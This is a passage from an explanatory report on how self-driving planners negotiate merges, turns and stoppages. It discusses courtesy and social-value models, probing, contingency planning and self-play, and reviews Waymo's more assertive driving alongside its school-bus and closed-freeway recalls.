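The definition matters because it helps determine a car's SAE level of automation. A level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over when asked. Smith writes that a car should arguably count as level 3 if, while waiting for remote assistance, it pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not."

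Texas's new system authorizes level 4 and level 5 cars, so a company whose cars were reclassified as level 3 might not be allowed to run them without a driver. The company would then have a strong reason to make its cars pull over before they ask for help, or keep moving safely while they wait. Waymo has not said how often its cars would fail such a test.

The standard would need exceptions. A car with a failed motor can't leave the lane, and one that has just been in a crash often shouldn't. A car on a bridge may have nowhere to go. A badly written rule could also make a car do something worse, such as cross a confusing intersection to reach a parking space on the far side. Smith's comparison with a human driver avoids many of these problems, because a careful driver would stay put in those cases too. Regulators would still have to decide how long a careful driver would wait, and they can't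 check a company's answer without the stoppage data.

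## Planning methods that negotiate with other drivers

Even if a regulator forbids a robotaxi to stay stopped in a traffic lane, its planner still needs a way to get the car moving. In heavy traffic, there may be no gap long enough until another driver makes one. Human drivers encourage others to make a gap by nosing forward or drifting toward the lane line, then watching whether anyone slows down. Researchers have been building planners that do something similar for at least a decade.

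A conventional planner predicts what other drivers will do before it chooses its own move. It treats the gaps between other vehicles as fixed, which causes the freezing robot problem. A negotiating planner predicts how other drivers would respond to each move the robotaxi could make, such as signaling or edging toward the line. It can therefore plan to use a gap that will open only when another driver makes room.

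### Predicting the other driver's response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) models the other driver as someone who also plans. The driver has a reward function, R_H, which scores things like keeping up speed, staying in the lane and not hitting anyone. The researchers learned this function from examples of human driving by finding the scores that would make the drivers' choices the best ones.

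The planner starts with the positions and speeds of both cars and a candidate plan for the robotaxi, u_R. It calculates the driver's best response, then looks for the plan that gives the robotaxi the highest reward, R_R, once the driver has responded:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The output is a few seconds of steering and acceleration. The car carries out the first step, and the planner repeats the calculation.

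With this method, a simulated car merged in front of a human driver to get the driver to slow down. At an intersection it backed up slightly, which prompted the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed either move as a signal. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) reported in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that a car using the method was more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

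The weakness of this approach is that the robotaxi always leads and the human always follows. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that this can make a planner too aggressive, because its plans rely on other drivers giving way to avoid a collision. If the modeled driver always brakes in time, the planner will rate cutting in as safe at almost any distance.

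### How much courtesy changes a merge

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, addressed this aggression by adding a courtesy term to the cost that the planner minimizes:

C = C_self + λ · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self covers the robotaxi's own safety, speed and comfort. C_H is the other driver's cost under the robotaxi's plan, and C_alt is what it would have been in some better alternative. λ weights the difference between the two, which is the inconvenience the robotaxi causes. The robotaxi gets no bonus for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative, and no penalty for delays it didn't cause.

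The table applies this formula to three ways of merging, with invented costs.

| Plan | Own cost | Inconvenience to the other driver | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead, close | 1 | 4 | **1** | 5 | 13 |
| Merge ahead, with more room | 2 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 5 |
| Slow down and merge behind | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The planner cuts in if λ is below a third, leaves more room if λ is between a third and 2, and lets the other driver pass if λ is above 2. If the planner faces the same choice with the next driver, a robotaxi with a λ of 3 will let that driver pass too.

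Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. As they raised λ, the weight on courtesy, the car left a larger gap when it merged and the human driver braked less. When the human was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them. At a left turn, the selfish car turned at once and forced the oncoming driver to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection. Courtesy therefore improves a pushy planner but would make a hesitant one hesitate more.

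The choice of alternative matters as much as λ. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of a robot car that was going straight. When C_alt was based on the robot car being absent or doing everything it could to help, the robot car slowed down and let the human in. When C_alt was based on the robot car continuing on its way, the robot car went first. Continuing is the more sensible baseline for a robotaxi with the right of way, because the other two treat ordinary use of the road as an imposition.

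People seem to drive with some courtesy. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions to 100 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California and tested them on 53 others. The version with a courtesy term produced paths closer to the ones people had driven. They acknowledge that λ, the weight on courtesy, is hard to set and that copying the human value may not be desirable. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared several courtesy strategies and found that, in moderate and heavy traffic, an egoistic one kept vehicles moving better than an altruistic one but was less safe.

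### Estimating whether a driver will yield

The courtesy weight describes how much the robotaxi's planner values other people's convenience. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated how much other drivers value everyone else's. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which is an angle φ that combines a driver's own reward with another person's:

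g = cos(φ) · (reward to self) + sin(φ) · (reward to other)

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and considers only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, gives equal weight to their own reward and the other person's. An altruistic driver is at 90°, and a competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other person's loss.

An oncoming driver might lose 2 seconds by slowing down but save a left-turning robotaxi 8 seconds. If the angle φ represents how the driver weighs the robotaxi's time against their own, slowing down is worth −2cos(φ) + 8sin(φ) to that driver. This is positive when φ is above about 14°, so a prosocial driver would make room and an egoistic one would not. If the planner estimates 20° for a driver whose true angle is 10°, the robotaxi will turn in front of a driver who won't slow down.

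To estimate the angle, the planner predicts a path for each of several values of φ and checks which one best matches what the driver has done so far. It then calculates plans for all the cars together, so that each plan is the best response to the others. This method doesn't assume that the robotaxi leads, but the calculation gets much harder with more vehicles.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other vehicles as moving obstacles that kept to their lanes.

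| Prediction method | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 |
| Drivers respond to one another, all egoistic | 0.95 |
| Best fixed angle for each driver | 0.82 |
| Angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

Updating the angle helped because drivers changed their behavior. In one merge, the driver in the lane left too little room at first, but a few seconds later dropped back, let the other car in and closed the gap again.

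In a simulated left turn, two egoistic drivers went straight past the self-driving car. A third, altruistic driver slowed down, and the car turned in the gap. A planner that waited for all the oncoming cars to pass might never have turned in congested traffic. But this was a demonstration with drivers whose behavior fitted the model, and we can't work out from a 25 percent smaller prediction error how many seconds a robotaxi would save on a real street.

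An accurate estimate can also come late. In a simulated merge, the estimate was inaccurate until the self-driving car approached the end of its lane, because the two vehicles had hardly affected each other before then. By that point, a robotaxi on a ramp has little room left to merge.

### Creeping forward to find out

A robotaxi can find out sooner whether another driver will yield by doing something that driver has to react to. Suppose it meets another car at walking pace at an intersection, and the planner estimates a 60 percent chance that the other driver will yield. Waiting adds a 10-second delay. Going adds no delay if the driver yields, but otherwise leads to a false start, which the planner counts as a 100-second delay. Going at once therefore adds 40 seconds on average, so a planner with only these two options waits.

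Now add the option of creeping forward for one second. Suppose that a driver who intends to yield slows down in response 90 percent of the time, and one who doesn't intend to yield slows down 10 percent of the time. If the other car slows, the chance that its driver is yielding rises to

0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

Going now causes an average delay of about 7 seconds, which is less than waiting would. If the other car doesn't slow, the chance falls to 14 percent and the robotaxi should wait.

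| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Go at once | 40 s |
| Wait for the other car | 10 s |
| Creep once, then decide | 9.2 s |
| Creep again if the other car slows, then decide | 7.1 s |

The second creep helps because two signs of slowing raise the chance of yielding to about 99 percent, assuming the driver's two reactions are independent. But this works only if the robotaxi can back out with little delay. If a mistake meant a crash, counted as a 10,000-second delay, going would still lose an average of 82 seconds after both signs, and the robotaxi should wait.

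A planning problem with hidden information of this kind is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and is usually too slow to solve exactly in traffic. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues used a shortcut, rewarding the car for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver as well as for driving well. The car then began to inch into intersections and nudge toward other lanes.

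In a driving simulator study, eight people drove while either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. The self-driving car identified distracted drivers more accurately when it probed their reactions with its own movements than when it only watched. At the intersection, it inched forward, then stopped and even backed up if the driver was distracted. The study did not measure how much time this saved.

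A self-driving car that only watches other drivers can also misjudge what they want. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a self-driving car that didn't probe wrongly inferred that the human driver wanted to go only as fast as the self-driving car was going.

Mustafa and colleagues' planner samples many possible paths for the car. For each path, a neural network trained on recorded traffic generates several possible reactions from other drivers, step by step. The planner scores the path by its average penalty and collision risk across those reactions, then combines all the paths, giving the best-scoring ones the most weight. Creeping scores well if it leads to situations where the right next move is clear, so the planner doesn't need a separate reward for information. In simulation, this method was safer and more efficient than predicting first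 and then planning.

Sampling can miss rare reactions. If 5 percent of drivers would refuse to yield and the planner samples 10 reactions to a path, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them will be a refusal. Mustafa and colleagues also limit the network to its most likely outputs at each step to save time, which could hide unusual behavior. They then spread each sample over a range of nearby positions, but this is more likely to cover a driver who brakes slightly late than one who speeds up.

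Creeping also reveals what is behind an obstruction. Suppose a parked truck hides a lane. The truck's corner is 5 meters to the side of the robotaxi's sensor, and the middle of the lane is 2 meters beyond the truck's outer edge. If the sensor is 2 meters short of that edge, it can see about 10 meters up the lane. At 0.2 meters short, it can see 55 meters, almost enough for a 4.1-second gap at 50 km/h. Most of the improvement comes in the last half meter. If the sensor were on the roof, 2 meters behind the car's nose, the nose would already be in traffic by the time the sensor had a good view. A sensor on the front corner would avoid this.

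Some encounters need less elaborate planning. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) compared a POMDP with a simple controller that could drive on, yield, brake hard or speed up. In 1,500 simulated encounters with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, both kept a safe distance. But the simulated pedestrians chose a gap and crossed at constant speed whatever the car did, so the test did not involve negotiation.

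### Committing only to the next move

Contingency planning lets a car proceed before its planner has determined how an encounter with another driver will end. Suppose a robotaxi traveling at 10 meters per second is 40 meters from a narrow stretch of street, and an oncoming driver may pull aside or keep coming. A planner that must use one plan for both cases has to slow the car now. A contingency planner prepares two plans, one for each case, that begin the same way, and postpones the choice between them.

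The time available for this depends on how hard the robotaxi brakes. With a half-second response time and braking at 4 meters per second squared, it needs 17.5 meters to stop, so it can continue for about 2.2 seconds before it has to choose. At a more comfortable 2 meters per second squared, it has only one second. If the oncoming driver pulls aside in time, the robotaxi avoids a full stop, which would have delayed it by at least 5 seconds at that gentler rate of braking and accelerating.

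Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, write the problem as

minimize Σ π_s · J_s, with identical controls in every branch until time k_b

where π_s is the probability of outcome s, J_s is the cost of the plan for it, and k_b is the moment when the plans separate. The inputs are a map and a set of predicted paths for each nearby vehicle. For each prediction, the planner works out a corridor that the car could drive through, then merges corridors that overlap heavily so that there are fewer plans to calculate. It also calculates how long the car can stay inside all the remaining corridors at once, which limits how long it can postpone the decision.

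These settings can make the car hesitate again. If the planner merges corridors too readily, the car has only the narrow space they share and drives more cautiously. If k_b is too early, the car has to commit before the other driver's intention is clear, and if it is too late, the car may miss its chance. The plans also cover only the behavior that the software predicts. The stricter fallback in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* avoids that weakness, but it makes the car miss more openings.

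In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) used the CARLA driving simulator to compare a learned contingency planner with planners that committed to a fixed sequence of actions. They found that fixed plans "fundamentally fail" in the scenarios tested, which required a car to respond to what others did. Such scenarios favor contingency planning, but left turns and narrow streets require the same kind of response.

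Contingency planning can be combined with the earlier methods. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a planner active if its predictions depend on what the car does, and passive if they don't. A passive planner waits for the oncoming driver's intention to become clear, while an active one can choose a first move that reveals it sooner.

### Learning when to go

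A neural network can also learn to choose moves directly. It takes the road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, or raw sensor data in an end-to-end system, and outputs a steering and acceleration command or a short path.

The simplest approach is to train a network to copy recorded human driving, but the network can learn to hesitate. If a driver waits 10 seconds at a stop line and is recorded ten times a second, the recording contains about 99 examples of staying stopped and one of setting off. The network can match nearly all of these examples by learning that a stopped car should stay stopped.

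With reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions in simulation and gets a reward for good results. The reward can also make it too cautious. Mertens and colleagues found that their simulated driver would have learned to brake to a standstill, because a stationary car avoids collisions. They added a penalty for driving below a minimum speed, v_min = √(2 × 1 m/s² × d), where d is the clear distance ahead, up to the speed limit. With 50 meters clear, the minimum was 10 meters per second. The car could still stop in time from that speed with very gentle braking, so the penalty discouraged needlessly slow driving without forcing the car to take risks.

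The same policy (the learned rule that chooses the car's actions) can also be both hesitant and reckless. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compares how policies learned from recorded driving handle a difficult highway merge. The baseline policy was slow to line up with the lane, then accelerated too hard and hit the other vehicle. Another policy, trained with more emphasis on situations where its predictions were uncertain, got into position early and merged smoothly in front of the other vehicle. This is a single illustrative case, but it suggests some late, risky moves begin as hesitation.

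In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulation, and each car acts on what it can observe. As the policy improves, the other cars on the road also drive better. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained up to 64 cars at a time this way and reported that they crashed and left the road far less often than in earlier work.

Cars trained with Gigaflow, a simulator and training method from 2025, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents, counting both collisions and leaving the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites crash rates for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometers across the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometers in San Francisco.

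The figures aren't directly comparable, because Gigaflow's cars shared the road with copies of themselves. *TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow as the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving, but notes that it used only synthetic maps and that all its vehicles handled alike. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to build a similar system for real streets in Tartu, Estonia.

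In self-play, copies of a policy can also settle on conventions that people don't share. If every simulated car yields to the car on its left, there are no collisions or standoffs, and the policy earns the same reward as it would for yielding to the right. On an American street, it would then go and yield at the wrong times. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this drift away from human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for actions that a separate model, trained on human data, rates as likely. This should make the car easier to negotiate with, but giving that reward too much weight would limit what the policy can learn through self-play.

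Training can also include too few standoffs because they are rare. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that self-play picks every traffic scenario with equal probability by default. If one scenario in 1,000 contains a standoff, the policy gets very little practice at resolving standoffs unless engineers add more.

### Adding a separate safety check

Any of these planners can have a separate safety check on its output, like the layer that verifies trajectories in Waymo's cars. The check can apply the same rule as *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, so that the car makes a proposed move only if it would still have a safe way out afterwards. The check works regardless of how the planner chose the move, which is especially useful for neural networks because their reasoning is hard to inspect.

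Negotiation can work even with a strict check. In the earlier merging example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety required a driver at 25 meters per second to be 62 meters behind the robotaxi. If that driver is only 40 meters back, the merge fails the check. But the robotaxi can stay on the ramp, match the speed of traffic and signal. If the driver slows to 23 meters per second, the required distance falls to about 48 meters, and the gap grows by 2 meters every second. The merge passes the check about 4 seconds later, if there is enough room ahead. If the driver doesn't slow down, the robotaxi has lost a few seconds but taken no additional risk.

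The freezing problem returns when other drivers make room only after the robotaxi has started to enter. In a slow queue at 5 meters per second, the same formula requires 6.6 meters in front of the robotaxi and 6.6 behind, or about 18 meters of clear road including 5 meters for the car itself. Drivers in a queue rarely leave that much, and they may not open a gap until they see the robotaxi crossing the line. Even if the planner correctly predicts that they will yield, the check rejects the move every time.

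Engineers could relax the check by assuming that a driver who has seen the robotaxi won't speed up. This would cut the distance needed behind the robotaxi from 6.6 meters to 4.1. But the check would then rely on a prediction about that driver, which it was meant to avoid. A safer improvement is to build the check's limits into the planner, so that it looks for moves that will pass instead of repeatedly proposing the same rejected merge. Engineers can train a learned policy with the check switched on for the same reason.

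### If the model of the other driver is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that a negotiating planner can drive into somebody's path if its model of other drivers is wrong, whereas a timid planner with a bad model wastes time. If the model predicts that 95 percent of drivers will yield but only 80 percent do, the robotaxi will meet four times as many drivers who refuse as its planner allowed for.

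There are good reasons to expect such errors. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that researchers still lack fundamental knowledge of how drivers influence each other from moment to moment. In their study of probing, Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that their driver models might be inaccurate and that defensive drivers might become aggressive when a car nudges toward their own. They also hadn't tested whether people would accept being probed. Their car backed up for distracted drivers, so a driver could probably get the right of way by pretending not to notice it.

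Conventional planners also rely on a model of other drivers, since they assume that people ignore the robotaxi completely. That assumption is often wrong too, and acting on it can be harmful. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of crashes in California in which other drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57 percent of cases, many of them because the car did something the driver didn't expect. Those cars were early test vehicles, and a rear-end crash doesn't show that the car in front was hesitating, so the analysis only weakly supports bolder driving.

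Planners can negotiate with other drivers more safely by limiting the consequences of a wrong prediction. A robotaxi that is only creeping forward can stop almost at once, so it loses a second or two if the other driver doesn't yield. On a ramp, it can stay in its own lane until the gap has opened. Relying on a prediction is much riskier where the car has to commit before the other driver responds, as in a left turn across fast traffic. There the planner should require a gap that is already long enough for the turn, even if most oncoming drivers would slow down.

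Companies can also test the model against their own driving records. If the planner gave each of 1,000 drivers a 90 percent chance of yielding, about 900 should have yielded. If only 800 did, the planner is overconfident, and the car should become more cautious until engineers fix the model. If 980 did, the car is giving up openings it could safely have used. Companies would have to repeat the test after each major software update, because people may respond differently once the cars drive differently.

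## What happened when robotaxis were made more assertive

During 2025, Waymo made its cars drive more assertively while they were carrying passengers in San Francisco, so its fleet is the best available test of whether assertive driving is more dangerous.

### Waymo's change of style

Waymo's cars used to let the other car go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, collected accounts of more assertive driving. In September, a driver watched two Waymos change lanes simultaneously in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. At a wide four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signaling. Another Waymo startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he was past the front of the car.

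Passengers noticed the change too. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown. She was once stuck in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks they get around at least as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to alarm her.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. His example was a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around the truck rather than obstruct traffic.

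Some of the incidents in these accounts are not examples of useful assertiveness, which means taking shorter but safe gaps and moving first when entitled to. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that made a U-turn in front of a sign prohibiting it, which was more likely a mistake about the sign than deliberate assertiveness. One resident repeated a friend's story of a Waymo rolling through a stop, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely. Bindley also mentions that a Waymo killed a well-known neighborhood cat, but gives no evidence that the new driving style contributed.

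Waymo confirmed the change but doesn't appear to have published how much shorter its cars' critical gaps became, or how much time this saved. The cars were still cautious at times. The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans*, from 2025, describes a driver who got stuck between two Waymos because the one in front would not enter an intersection on a green light while people kept walking across. Less than three weeks after Bindley's article, Waymo's cars were blocking streets during the San Francisco blackout, and a more assertive planner would not have helped the ones that were waiting for a person to reply.

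### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla lets people who use Full Self-Driving adjust how assertively the car drives by choosing among several profiles. In October 2025 it introduced one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the Hurry profile. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and pointed out that the person behind the wheel was still responsible for obeying traffic law.

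NHTSA's response was milder than in 2022, when its concerns led Tesla to recall the rolling-stop feature. Rolling through a stop sign is always illegal, but a profile that changes lanes more often may not break any law. When a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, NHTSA also has no driver to hold responsible, so a company that makes its robotaxis more assertive is itself responsible for the result.

Tesla doesn't publish crash rates for its driving profiles, and they would be a poor test of assertiveness even if it did. People who like to hurry would choose the most assertive profile, and they might also pay less attention or drive on different roads. Waymo's passengers don't choose how assertively their car drives, so comparing its fleet before and after the change avoids this problem.

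### Whether the earlier caution prevented crashes

If the earlier caution had prevented many crashes, Waymo's record should have worsened after the change. The Autopian quotes a study by six Waymo researchers that covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers compared Waymo's crash rates with human benchmarks, separately for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury. They also sorted the crashes into 11 types.

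The largest total reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer such crashes with a reported injury (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer in which an airbag went off (76 to 98 percent). They also had 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

Hesitation at intersections can explain only some of the crashes that robotaxis avoid. Waiting longer to turn left can only prevent crashes that the robotaxi would have caused by turning too soon. Many other crashes happen because a human driver runs a red light, speeds or looks away, and a car that never does these things would avoid those crashes even if it turned promptly. The Autopian suggests that all-round sensors, not getting tired and deliberate timidity all contributed. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor matters.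 Long waits aren't enough on their own to prevent crashes, because the open-source system Autoware was often ultra-conservative and still crashed.

Waymo has since published figures for many more miles. Each row covers all driverless miles up to that point.

| Reported in | Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Bindley, December 2025 | 100 million | 91% |
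| Knutsson, data to December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% |
| Potter, November 2026 | Not given | 95% |

The middle row comes from Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, and the last from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A cumulative figure can hide a recent change, but subtraction gives a rough estimate of the rate in the newer miles. If the human crash rate is 100, Waymo's rate was 9 over the first 100 million miles and 8 over all 170.7 million. The rate over the 70.7 million miles in between was therefore about

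(170.7 × 8 − 100 × 9) ÷ 70.7 ≈ 6.6

The published percentages are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 4.7 to 8.5. Even 8.5 would be no worse than in the earlier miles. This assumes that the human benchmark stayed the same and that both figures use the same method.

Serious crashes are rare, so chance can also noticeably change the estimate. If human drivers would have had 40 over the same distance, for example, a 92 percent reduction would leave about three, and one more would lower the reduction to 90 percent. Crashes with any injury are more common, so chance affects their rate less. Waymo had 82 percent fewer of those, according to Potter, but without an earlier figure calculated in the same way, we can't tell whether they became more or less common.

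Waymo produced all these figures. The outside review of 78 crashes described earlier can partly check them, because it began in August 2025, around the time people noticed the new driving style. It found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might have shared the blame. Federal investigators have opened probes into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

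The extra caution therefore seems unlikely to have prevented many serious crashes. It may have prevented some minor ones, and Waymo may have made up for bolder driving by improving other parts of its software. The company also expanded into new areas, where crashes may be more or less common. A better comparison would separate the miles by software version and use the same streets and times of day, but only Waymo has the data for that.

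### Rear-end crashes and risky driving by others

A cautious car can also cause crashes, for instance by stopping when the driver behind expects it to go. Studies of crash reports have found that rear-end crashes are the most common kind involving self-driving cars, and that human drivers hit these cars from behind more often than they hit each other.

The number of rear-end crashes per mile is a better measure of whether hesitation is dangerous than their share of all crashes, because a large share can simply mean that the car avoids other kinds of crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 20 of them another vehicle hits theirs from behind. A robotaxi covers the same distance, gets hit from behind just as often, and avoids four-fifths of the other 80 crashes. It then has 36 crashes, and 20 of them, or 56 percent, are from behind. The share is nearly three times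 that of human drivers, although the robotaxi was hit from behind no more often than they were.

The Waymo researchers' results are somewhat reassuring on this point, since they found no statistically significant increase in any of their 11 types of crash. But the reduction in injuries was significant only for crashes between vehicles at intersections, crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcycles, secondary crashes, and single-vehicle crashes, not for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars therefore seem much better at avoiding other crashes than at avoiding being hit from behind, which partly depends on the driver following them.

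People may also take more risks around automated cars. In a field test in the Netherlands, 18 people drove their own cars on a controlled course and met both an ordinary car and one that only appeared to be driving itself. They accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of the car that seemed automated. This agrees with the recordings in which drivers cut in closer to Waymo's cars than to cars driven by people.

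Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, ran a supervised online experiment with 36 drivers, whom they classified as aggressive, moderate or defensive. The aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious with an automated car than with a human driver, and were more likely to behave aggressively. The questionnaires measured what drivers expected to do, and they might drive more carefully with their own car at risk.

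Pedestrians seem to react differently. In a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), they were more cautious around automated vehicles than around human drivers in all but one scenario. The researchers took this to mean that people see automated vehicles as more dangerous. Pedestrians also risk much worse injuries than drivers if a car fails to yield.

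Drivers followed Lyft's self-driving test cars more closely than they followed human-driven cars, seemingly in part because the test cars drove more steadily. A driver can follow a smooth, predictable car more closely at the same risk, so driving close to a robotaxi isn't always reckless. But the shorter distance becomes dangerous if the car sometimes brakes for no visible reason. Assertive driving should therefore make rear-end crashes less likely if it removes unnecessary stops. It could also discourage cut-ins once drivers learn that a robotaxi won't always make room. Waymo could test both ideas by comparing recordings from before and after it made its cars more assertive.

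### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Since the change, Waymo's cars have repeatedly gone when they should have stopped. In Austin, a car stopped briefly for a school bus, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

The first known case of the fault that led to the school-bus recall happened on September 22, 2025, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17. Because most of the violations came after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026.

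Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This suggests some improvement, but school buses don't run during the summer vacation, and some violations, such as the one on September 22, don't lead to a citation.

The freeway problem also came back after a software update. Waymo recalled its cars in the summer of 2026 because they had driven into construction zones. According to the filing with NHTSA, the remedy improved how the cars recognized these zones, gave the zones higher priority over other hazards, and slowed a car that detected it might be in one. Every driverless car had the new software by June 29, but eight incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software again on November 6 to reduce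 the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On November 9, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited a similar incident in which three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates the incident to November 5, so it may be one of the eight incidents or the November 9 incident under a different date.

Potter reports that on November 6, the day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which police drive slowly in front of all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo tried to pass the police and, Rivers reports, briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

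On November 11 the department changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety." The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. Waymo can still test there with a trained person at the wheel. After the order, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. To get the restriction lifted, it has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not set a date for its decision.

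On November 19, Waymo filed the closed-lane recall and the one over police hand signals. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal. For now, its cars are staying off freeways to avoid closed lanes there.

### Whether assertive driving caused these failures

It's hard to tell how much the more assertive style contributed to these incidents, because other things changed around the same time. The software release behind the first school-bus recall reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, the month of the tunnel lane change and the illegal U-turn. But Waymo opened freeways to the public that November, which gave its cars more chances to enter closed freeway lanes. The fleet also grew, so its cars encountered more buses and construction.

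Waymo could replay each incident in simulation to test whether assertiveness caused it. Engineers would run it once with the older, more cautious planner and the car's original, mistaken reading of the scene, and once with the assertive planner and a corrected reading. If only the cautious planner prevented the failure, assertiveness was the cause. If only the corrected reading prevented it, the cause was the car's failure to recognize the situation. If either change alone was enough, both contributed.

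Waymo doesn't appear to have published such a test, but what it has disclosed about the causes supports some tentative answers.

| Failure | Published cause | Would more caution have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into flooded lanes | Car detected the water but might slow instead of stopping | Probably |
| Passing school buses, fall 2025 | Car wrongly concluded that it was in the bus's way | Perhaps |
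| Passing school buses after the update | None yet | Unknown |
| Entering closed lanes, fall 2026 | Car recognized the closure improperly and failed to avoid it | Only if the car suspected a closure |
| Trying to pass a police traffic break | None | Unknown |

The flooding recall is the clearest case of too little caution, because the car detected the water but didn't respond strongly enough. But the recall doesn't show that the change to more assertive driving in San Francisco caused the weak response.

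The school-bus failures of 2025 are the most closely connected to assertiveness. The car moved to avoid obstructing another vehicle, and Ludwick gave a similar reason for the new driving style. But the feature that made the car move was an old one, and a change to the prediction software triggered the fault. Either a correct prediction or an absolute rule against passing a stop arm would have kept the car stopped. It isn't clear from the filing whether the software change was related to the new style.

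The recall notice quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, attributes the entries into closed lanes to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" them. Improperly recognizing a closed lane is an error in reading the scene. A planner that waits for an 8-second gap instead of a 5-second one will still drive into a closed lane if it has identified the lane as open. Failing to avoid the lane could also reflect a mistake in priorities, like the one Waymo acknowledged after the May incidents.

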